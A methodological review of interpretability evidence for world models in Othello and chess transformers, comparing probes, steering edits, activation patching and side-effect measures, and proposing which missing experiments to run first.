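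Chawla and colleagues use a matched control in a network trained on both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, a variant in which a move flips only the outermost discs of a line. The feature is which game is being played. To find the components that carry it, they set each component's output to zero and measured how much a probe's preference for the correct game fell. In the fifth layer, zeroing one attention head reduced this preference by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the head with the next largest effect.

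They then learned a direction for each important component on one set of positions and used it to steer the network on another set. All these positions were possible in both games. Without steering, ordinary Othello's moves received 0.48 of the probability that the network placed on moves legal in only one of the two games. Steering the main components together raised this share to 0.68 or lowered it to 0.01, depending on the direction of steering. Steering the runner-up head along a direction learned in the same way left the share unchanged.

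The control matches the main head in type, layer and how its direction was found, which makes it a much better control than random noise. The comparison is still uneven because several components acted together in the main test and only one in the control, and steering the main head alone had a weaker effect. The runner-up head was also known to matter little to the game probe, so its failure mostly confirms the earlier ranking.

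Removing the main components was less specific than steering them. The probability on legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964, while the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose by about 0.011. If both figures come from the same positions, about two thirds of the lost probability went to moves that are illegal in both games, which is general damage rather than confusion about which game is being played.

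### Player skill as a second feature in chess

A network trained on human games can gain from estimating how good the players are, because weak and strong players choose different moves. Karvonen therefore tested the same chess networks for a second feature, the players' Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength). Predicting the exact rating didn't separate the trained network from an untrained one well, because most of the players had similar ratings. The average error was 150 points with the trained network and 215 with the untrained one. The accuracies in the earlier table come from an easier task, telling players below 1550 from players above 2050.

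For the edit, Karvonen made a skill vector in two ways. One was the average activation in 2,000 games between strong players minus the average in 2,000 games between weak ones. The other was the difference between the probe's "high skill" and "low skill" directions. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves.

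| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large falls in win rate are weak evidence, since almost any damage to a chess network will make it lose more often. The rises are much harder to explain this way. After random moves, the 16-layer network won 2.6 times as many games with the skill vector added. Karvonen suggests that the network infers from the random moves that the players are weak and imitates weak play, and that the skill vector corrects this.

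Board edits change which moves the network treats as legal. Skill edits change how good its moves are, but more than 98% of the moves stay legal throughout. This is the contrast a discriminant test needs. Both features are tested with the same kinds of probe and edit, so a weakness common to the methods is unlikely to explain both results.

However, the 98% figure was partly a condition of the test, because Karvonen made sure that the edits met it. The finding is that some edit strength changes skill a lot and legality only a little. That small change in legality can still be a large relative increase in illegal moves. The unedited networks made 0.2% and 0.4% illegal moves, so an edited network with just under 2% would make roughly five to ten times as many.

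### Side effects and how to measure them

An edit can change the right output and still disturb other features. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe no longer detected it, but the other pawns also became less distinct, even though nothing in the rules of chess connects deleting one pawn with the positions of the others.

Overlap between the probe's directions is a likely cause. If w_c2 and w_b2 are the directions for a pawn on c2 and on b2, subtracting a·w_c2 changes the probe's score for a pawn on b2 by

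−a (w_c2 · w_b2)

This depends only on the probe's weights, so a researcher can calculate it before running the edit. Any further blurring must come from what later layers do with the changed vector. Some overlap may be unavoidable. Lee and colleagues' compact Othello probe described the 64 squares with vectors of 52 numbers each, and at most 52 such vectors can be at right angles to one another.

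Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, developed a systematic way to score side effects in language models. Their benchmark tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing the others. For example, the researcher takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds a city's continent and copies it from a sentence about Tokyo into a sentence about Paris. There are two scores:

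- **Cause** is the share of cases in which the targeted answer changes as intended, so that the model places Paris in Asia.
- **Isolation** is the share of cases in which other answers stay the same, so that people in Paris still speak French.

The final score is the average of the two. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, later adopted the same measures. The table shows some results for the language model Llama 2 7B on entities that were not in the methods' training data.

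| How the method chose what to swap | Average of cause and isolation |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% |
| Directions trained to change the target | 56.5% |
| Directions trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1% |

The directions from probes did worse than directions trained on the effects of swaps, and training for isolation helped further. But the average of the cause and isolation scores is hard to interpret by itself. If the model's answers are right to begin with, an edit that does nothing gets 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages 50%. The sparse autoencoder and the linear probe averaged slightly less than that. It is better to report the two scores separately.

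The usual error count for Othello edits already includes both failures of cause and failures of isolation. When an edit turns d4 from "yours" to "mine" after c4, failing to make b4 legal is a failure of cause, and losing c5, which should stay legal, is a failure of isolation. Counting the two separately would show whether the remaining errors come from edits that are too weak or from edits that change more than they should. Because the count covers only legal moves, a researcher still has to probe the rest of the board to find side effects on squares that don't affect the current moves.

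### Interventions that succeed on untrained networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that richness is a problem for interventions as well as probes if the intervention is flexible enough, even though interventions test the network's behaviour.

They studied a method that tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the order in which two names appear in a sentence.
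2. An alignment map converts the network's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher reserves some of these for the variable.
3. The researcher swaps the reserved coordinates between two runs, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network finish.
4. The score is the share of swaps after which the output is what the algorithm predicts.

Training adjusts the map to raise the score while the network stays frozen. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map gives a perfect score. Their main idea is that if each input produces a different activation, and some activation produces each possible output, a sufficiently complicated map can connect every swap to an activation that gives the desired answer.

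Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In a simple task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, nonlinear maps scored over 80% on a randomly initialised network. In the name-completion task, they reached 100% on randomly initialised language models and also succeeded on two small trained models that had never learned the task. If a method finds the algorithm in a random network, then finding it in a trained network is no evidence that the trained network uses it.

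Linear maps were more informative. On a 410-million-parameter language model, they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed its performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues caution that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and that these maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may also have learned part of the task.

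The flexible maps did well on new sentences but failed when all the names in the test sentences were absent from training. This is the same memorisation problem as in control tasks. Testing on new examples is not enough if they reuse parts that the method could have memorised.

Othello edits are less exposed to this problem. Researchers fit the probe to the board state, not to the moves they hope to produce, and a vector edit then adds the same direction in every position. Edits also work on boards that no legal game can reach, which is a harder test than another sample of ordinary games. Li and colleagues first edited through a nonlinear probe, which made the edits more flexible, but they fitted that probe to the board state too.

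### How much overlap to expect

Features of the same game are related, so evidence for one should often look like evidence for another. Zero overlap is therefore usually the wrong standard for a discriminant test, and Campbell and Fiske's criteria don't require it. In a board game, a researcher can instead use the rules to predict how large the overlap should be.

Take the two labels "flipped by the last move" and "yours". A disc that has just flipped is always "yours" for the player about to move. If a given square is "flipped" with probability p and "yours" with probability q, the correlation between the two labels is

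r = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

If p is 0.05 and q is 0.25, then r is about 0.40, and the readings of two perfect probes would correlate at exactly this value. A correlation near 0.40 would therefore not indicate a problem. A correlation of 0.80 would suggest that both probes are picking up something beyond what the rules imply, and one near zero would mean that at least one probe is failing.

*Case Study*, Mechanistic Validity's page on probing, suggests also checking whether a probe for one concept scores low when applied to another. We can again use the rules to work out how low the score should be. With the same invented numbers, a perfect "yours" probe used to find flipped discs would find all of them, but only one in five of its positive answers would be correct, giving an F1 of 0.33. The real flipped-disc probes reached 0.97, so they must be using more information than "yours" unless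 nearly all of the opponent's discs had just flipped. The probing results therefore separate the two features, although the published edits don't show whether "flipped" has an effect of its own.

An isolation test that ignores expected overlap can penalise a model for a correct inference. In RAVEL, an edit to a city's country scores lower on isolation if the model's answer about the city's continent also changes. But if Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so the second change is a reasonable inference from the first. Huang and colleagues found that some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, while language and continent could be separated. They note that a perfect score may not be possible. An isolation test would be fairer if it left out consequences of the edited fact.

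Chawla and colleagues provide the best real example of a prediction from the rules. For each square, they calculated how often ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip give it different states after the same moves. They then measured how much the network's representations of that square differed between the games. In the last layer, the difference in states accounted for 95% of the variation in the difference in representations (R² = 0.95), up from 35% in the fifth layer. The representations of "empty" were nearly identical in both games, as expected, because under both sets of rules an occupied square stays occupied.

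This result is more informative than merely finding that the representations differ, because neither complete overlap nor complete separation would have matched the rules. However, discs probably also flip often on the squares where the games often disagree, and the representations of those squares might vary more for that reason alone. A researcher could use the replay program to count flips on each square, then check whether disagreement between the games still predicts the difference in representations among squares where discs flip equally often.

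## Empty cells: what the published matrix leaves unresolved

Published results fill just over half of a matrix of five features by four kinds of test. In the table below, 0 is the null baseline and 1 is a perfect result. "OthelloGPT" is the version trained on random games, "chess-16" is Karvonen's 16-layer network, and "chess-12" is Davis and colleagues' 12-layer network. The tic-tac-toe model is a language model that reads a description of the board in its prompt, which Nagar and Tan (2026) trained in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*.

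| Feature | Linear probe | Probe-vector editing | Activation patching | Effect on other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board state | OthelloGPT 0.99; chess-16 0.98; chess-12 0.77 | OthelloGPT 0.96 (recolour a disc), 0.99 (erase one); chess-16 0.87; chess-12 0.81 | Tic-tac-toe 0.61; none found for OthelloGPT, chess-16 or chess-12 | Chess-16: other pawns less distinct (no score) |
| Flipped discs | OthelloGPT: F1 of 0.97 (no null) | OthelloGPT 0.71 | None found | None found |
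| Legality of the played move | OthelloGPT 0.78 (null: guessing) | None found | None found | None found |
| Legal next moves | OthelloGPT: output map applied to each layer, no trained probe | None found | Impossible with the board held fixed | OthelloGPT: ablation hits the target pattern about four times as often as a control pattern |
| Player skill | Chess-16 0.69 | Chess-16: wins rise from 16.7% to 42.2% (no ceiling) | None found | Chess-16: over 98% of moves stay legal |

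Six of the 20 cells contain a scaled score, six contain a result without one, and eight are empty. The gaps are mostly in the right-hand columns. Researchers have read every feature in some way, but the only patching score comes from a language model, and no side effect has a scaled score. The patching and side-effect columns matter most for addressing the weaknesses of the existing evidence, because patching doesn't depend on a probe and side effects show how specific an edit is.

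A test marked "None found" may still have been run. Some work on OthelloGPT has appeared only on forums, including a 2025 post on the network's circuits by Wong that Chawla and colleagues cite. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maar of "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. Any activation swaps in that study would belong in the flipped-disc row.

Karvonen's best skill edits used average activations rather than a probe, so the table's probe-vector column gives the best probe-derived edit instead. That edit did almost as well in chess-16 (42.2% of games won, against 43.2%) but clearly worse in the 8-layer network (24.7% against 31.3%). These games began with 20 random moves. If the network's usual win rate of 69.6% is the ceiling, the chess-16 edit scores 0.48. But random moves can leave a position that even a strong player would lose, so the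 real ceiling is probably lower and the score higher.

### Why cells are empty

Some tests are missing because nobody seems to have run them. Cao and colleagues leave edits of move legality to future work. Nobody seems to have measured the side effects of flipped-disc edits either, although the necessary probes and vectors have existed since 2023.

Other tests exist only for a different kind of model. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of nearly identical tic-tac-toe boards with different best moves, and swapped the residual stream at the answer position for the one from the paired board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the paired board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a swap and 12 when the swap came from an unrelated board. The unrelated board is a good control. The 66 may be close to the maximum, since the model chose the best move on at most 74% of test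 boards.

However, this swap is weak evidence about board state in OthelloGPT. The tic-tac-toe model has the board in its prompt, so it doesn't need to infer it from moves. Because so few layers remain after the swap, the swapped vector may contain the chosen move rather than the board. The same swap had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21, which fits this explanation because later layers could still read the original board from the prompt. Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead swaps are also weak evidence for this row, because the Leela network receives the board too.

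A third group of results lacks a baseline. Davis and colleagues' "patch", which adds a later activation instead of swapping it in, left 0.620 of the probability on moves legal on the later board. They don't report the unedited network's figure for that board. If that figure were 0.60, the patch would have done almost nothing, but if it were 0.30, the effect would have been large. The missing baseline for the flipped-disc probe is easier to supply, because a replay program can count how often discs flip. Even with a baseline of 0.33, the F1 calculated earlier for a perfect "yours" probe on invented frequencies, the flipped-disc probe would score about 0.96.

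Finally, some cells can't be filled. In ordinary Othello, the relative board determines the legal next moves, so no swap between real games can change the legal moves while keeping the board the same. Player skill has no meaning in a network trained on random games. Researchers should not count these cells as missing evidence.

Some other evidence fits none of the four columns. Singh and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's rule-like neurons with the outputs of the decision trees that describe them, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, accuracy fell sharply. This is good evidence that the trees capture what these neurons contribute, but the replacement is neither a probe-vector edit nor a swap between runs.

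### Cells from different models

Campbell and Fiske's matrix uses one group of people throughout, but the table above combines results from four models. A difference between two cells could therefore come from the feature, the model or the test.

The board-state row shows how large the last two effects can be. Its editing scores range from 0.81 to 0.99 even though the feature is the same throughout, so a difference of 0.1 between an Othello feature and a chess feature cannot be interpreted. The difference between recolouring a disc (0.96) and editing a flipped disc (0.71) is more informative because both scores come from OthelloGPT and are based on errors in its legal-move predictions.

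Pooling results across networks can also suggest agreement that no single network has shown. In one of the 24 chess networks in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, a board probe's accuracy rounds to 100%. Combining that result with chess-16's editing score of 0.87 would suggest strong convergence, but nobody seems to have edited the board representation in the probed network.

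Even control results don't carry over from one model to another. In chess-12, random vectors of the same length as the probe edits almost never changed the top move. In the tic-tac-toe model, random vectors disrupted the output, while vectors of the same length representing the side to move did not.

Only two networks in the table allow a full comparison of two features and two methods. OthelloGPT has probes and edits for board state and flipped discs, and chess-16 has them for board state and player skill. No network has been tested on all three features.

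### What follows from a missing result

An empty cell is compatible with success and with failure. If c of n features show convergence and u are untested, then

c/n ≤ true share that converge ≤ (c + u)/n

In OthelloGPT, probing and editing results agree for board state and flipped discs, but nobody seems to have edited a third feature, the legality of the played move. Agreement across the three features is therefore between two thirds and 100%. Reporting agreement on "100% of tested features" is accurate, but applying that figure to all three assumes that the results for legality would also agree.

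The flipped-disc result is uncertain, because the edit may work only by pushing along the "yours" direction. Counting that feature as unresolved widens the range to between one third and one.

The same method can bound an average score. The two OthelloGPT edits score 0.96 and 0.71. If a legality edit would do no worse than no edit, the average for the three features lies between 0.56 and 0.89. These bounds are wide, but they don't depend on why the third result is missing.

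The empty cells in the published matrix are unlikely to be random. Board state has an established benchmark, but editing the legality of the played move requires a new measure of success. Probe-vector editing also requires a working probe, so that column rarely includes features that linear probes can't read.

Researchers are probably also more likely to publish edits that work. Suppose edits would work for six of ten features, and researchers publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. On average, they would publish 5.4 successes and 1.2 failures, so the published success rate would be 82% when the true rate is 60%. There are signs of such selection. Karvonen mentions that earlier researchers also tried their techniques on an Othello model trained on human games and "had poor results", but Nanda and colleagues' paper covers only the model trained on random games.

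Selection can also raise the numbers within a cell. Karvonen reports the best result for each kind of edit. Excluding the 12 squares around the centre raises Singh and colleagues' contrast with the control pattern from about four times to ten times, but they report both versions. Researchers also publish negative results, including those from Davis and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder edits and the attacks on the 24 chess networks. The bias is therefore a reason to avoid extrapolating from the filled cells, but it doesn't justify assuming that the empty ones represent unpublished failures.

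### Three explanations of the legality probe

A linear probe detects illegal moves in OthelloGPT with 89% accuracy. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The network uses legality when it predicts later moves.
- The signal is a by-product of an unexpected input and has no further role.
- The probe detects something odd about the board, such as a new disc that flipped nothing.

Research on language models shows that the by-product explanation is realistic. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) identified which components feed a probe for toxicity or truthfulness and which feed the model's output. Removing the components that fed only the output changed the model's behaviour every time. Removing those that fed only the probe never changed the behaviour in three of the four tests, and changed it 25% of the time in the fourth.

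Nagar and Tan found a gap of this kind for legality. Probes separated legal tic-tac-toe boards from unreachable ones perfectly, even before the model was trained on the game. The trained model nevertheless responded to unreachable boards with ordinary legal moves. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that training rewarded this behaviour and that the probes may have relied partly on the number of symbols on the board. The result shows that legality can be readable without visibly affecting behaviour, but the legality of a whole board is a different feature from the legality of one move.

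One result also suggests that OthelloGPT uses a move's legality only briefly, if at all. Cao and colleagues replaced a move and let the network continue the game by itself, then measured how far its activations moved from those of the original game. More than eight moves later, the distance after an illegal replacement was within 0.5% of the distance after a different legal one. This is a coarse test, though, because any two games drift apart, and activations equally far from the original can encode different information.

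The three explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Explanation | Push along the legality direction, with board directions removed | Undo the last move's flips on the represented board | Give the network legal but very unlikely moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses legality | Predicted moves change | Either result is possible | Probe reads them as legal |
| By-product of an unexpected input | Predicted moves stay the same | Legality reading hardly changes | Probe reads many as illegal |
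| Restates an oddity in the board | Predicted moves stay the same | Probe reads the move as illegal | Probe reads them as legal |

For the second test, the researcher takes a legal move that flipped two discs and edits both back to their old colour, so that the represented board looks as if the move had flanked nothing. Lee and colleagues have shown that editing several squares at once can work. Recolouring two unrelated discs would be a suitable control. If the edit and the legality probe use the same layer, the researcher doesn't need to run the network again, because the change in the legality score depends only on how much the board vectors overlap with the legality direction. A large overlap for the flipped discs and a small one for the control discs would favour the third explanation.

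Researchers can't run the third test on OthelloGPT. In the random games it was trained on, all legal moves are equally likely, so the only very unlikely moves are illegal ones. A network trained on human chess games gives some legal blunders almost no probability, and a researcher could compare these with equally improbable illegal moves. If the probe doesn't distinguish the two, it is detecting low probability rather than illegality.

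The explanations can also each be partly true. The network might derive a separate legality signal from the fact that a move flipped nothing, and then use that signal. A single successful edit would show that the network uses the signal, but not where the signal came from.

If the first test has no effect, the edit could be at fault. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares can read a feature well but have no effect when researchers use them for editing. Such probes tend to pick directions in which the activations hardly vary. Adding a penalty on large weights, and choosing its strength by how well the edits worked, fixed the problem in a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B. Cao and colleagues also used a penalty, but they chose its strength by classification performance and ended up with the weakest value they tried. They fitted a different kind of classifier,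 so the same problem may not arise, but their legality vector is still a risky choice for an edit.

Removing the legality direction would not settle whether the network uses legality either. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a network needs a feature. After the ablation, the researcher should train a new probe. If legality can still be decoded with the new probe, the network could be using the information that remains.

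### Which cells to fill first

A missing test is most valuable when its result is hard to predict and would rule out explanations that are still plausible. By that standard, the missing tests should rank roughly as follows.

1. **Edit the legality of the played move in OthelloGPT.** This could show whether the network uses a feature that its training never required it to represent. It would also reduce the range for the three OthelloGPT features to a single value, either two thirds or one. The researcher can choose the probe's penalty by testing board-state edits and then keep the same setting for legality, which avoids tuning the edit on the result of interest. Cao and colleagues have already built suitable inputs. They split 3,923 games at one move into 34,546 branches, and the branches of a game differ in only that token. A replication should draw its games from another source, because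 all of theirs come from the first percent or two of a single sorted file.

2. **Edit the board in the middle layers of the 24 chess networks.** Karvonen's edits and the claim that the probed board has no causal role are the sharpest disagreement in the published results. If middle-layer edits work in these networks, the disagreement comes mainly from probing the last layer. If they fail, successful board edits are less general than the table suggests. This test comes second because Karvonen's layer-by-layer results make success fairly likely.

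3. **Repeat the flipped-disc edit without its "yours" component, and measure side effects in the same run.** If the effect disappears, flipped discs no longer count as a convergent feature. With legality still untested, the share for the three OthelloGPT features would then lie between one third and two thirds. Running the board-state and flipped-disc probes after each edit would also give the last column its first scaled scores, at little extra cost.

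4. **Swap board information between two runs of OthelloGPT.** This would test the board representation without a probe's direction. Cao and colleagues have 1,000 useful pairs, each with one move that flips a single disc and another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc alone. But the two runs are identical until the last token, so swapping the whole residual vector there would reproduce the other run exactly. The test could not fail, and its success would be meaningless. The researcher should instead swap the outputs of individual attention heads or MLPs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) suggests some candidates. In one game, it traced how attention copies information about discs from earlier moves to the current one, although the three largest contributions accounted for only a small part of the result. A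 successful swap would make the evidence more independent, but it would probably not change the conclusion that the network can use the board.

5. **Swap player skill between two chess games.** The games would have to reach the same position, one between strong players and the other between weak ones. Such pairs are probably rare after the opening, when the moves reveal more about skill. The existing edits already change the quality of play in both directions, and there is still no clear ceiling for scoring a swap, so this test would settle the least.
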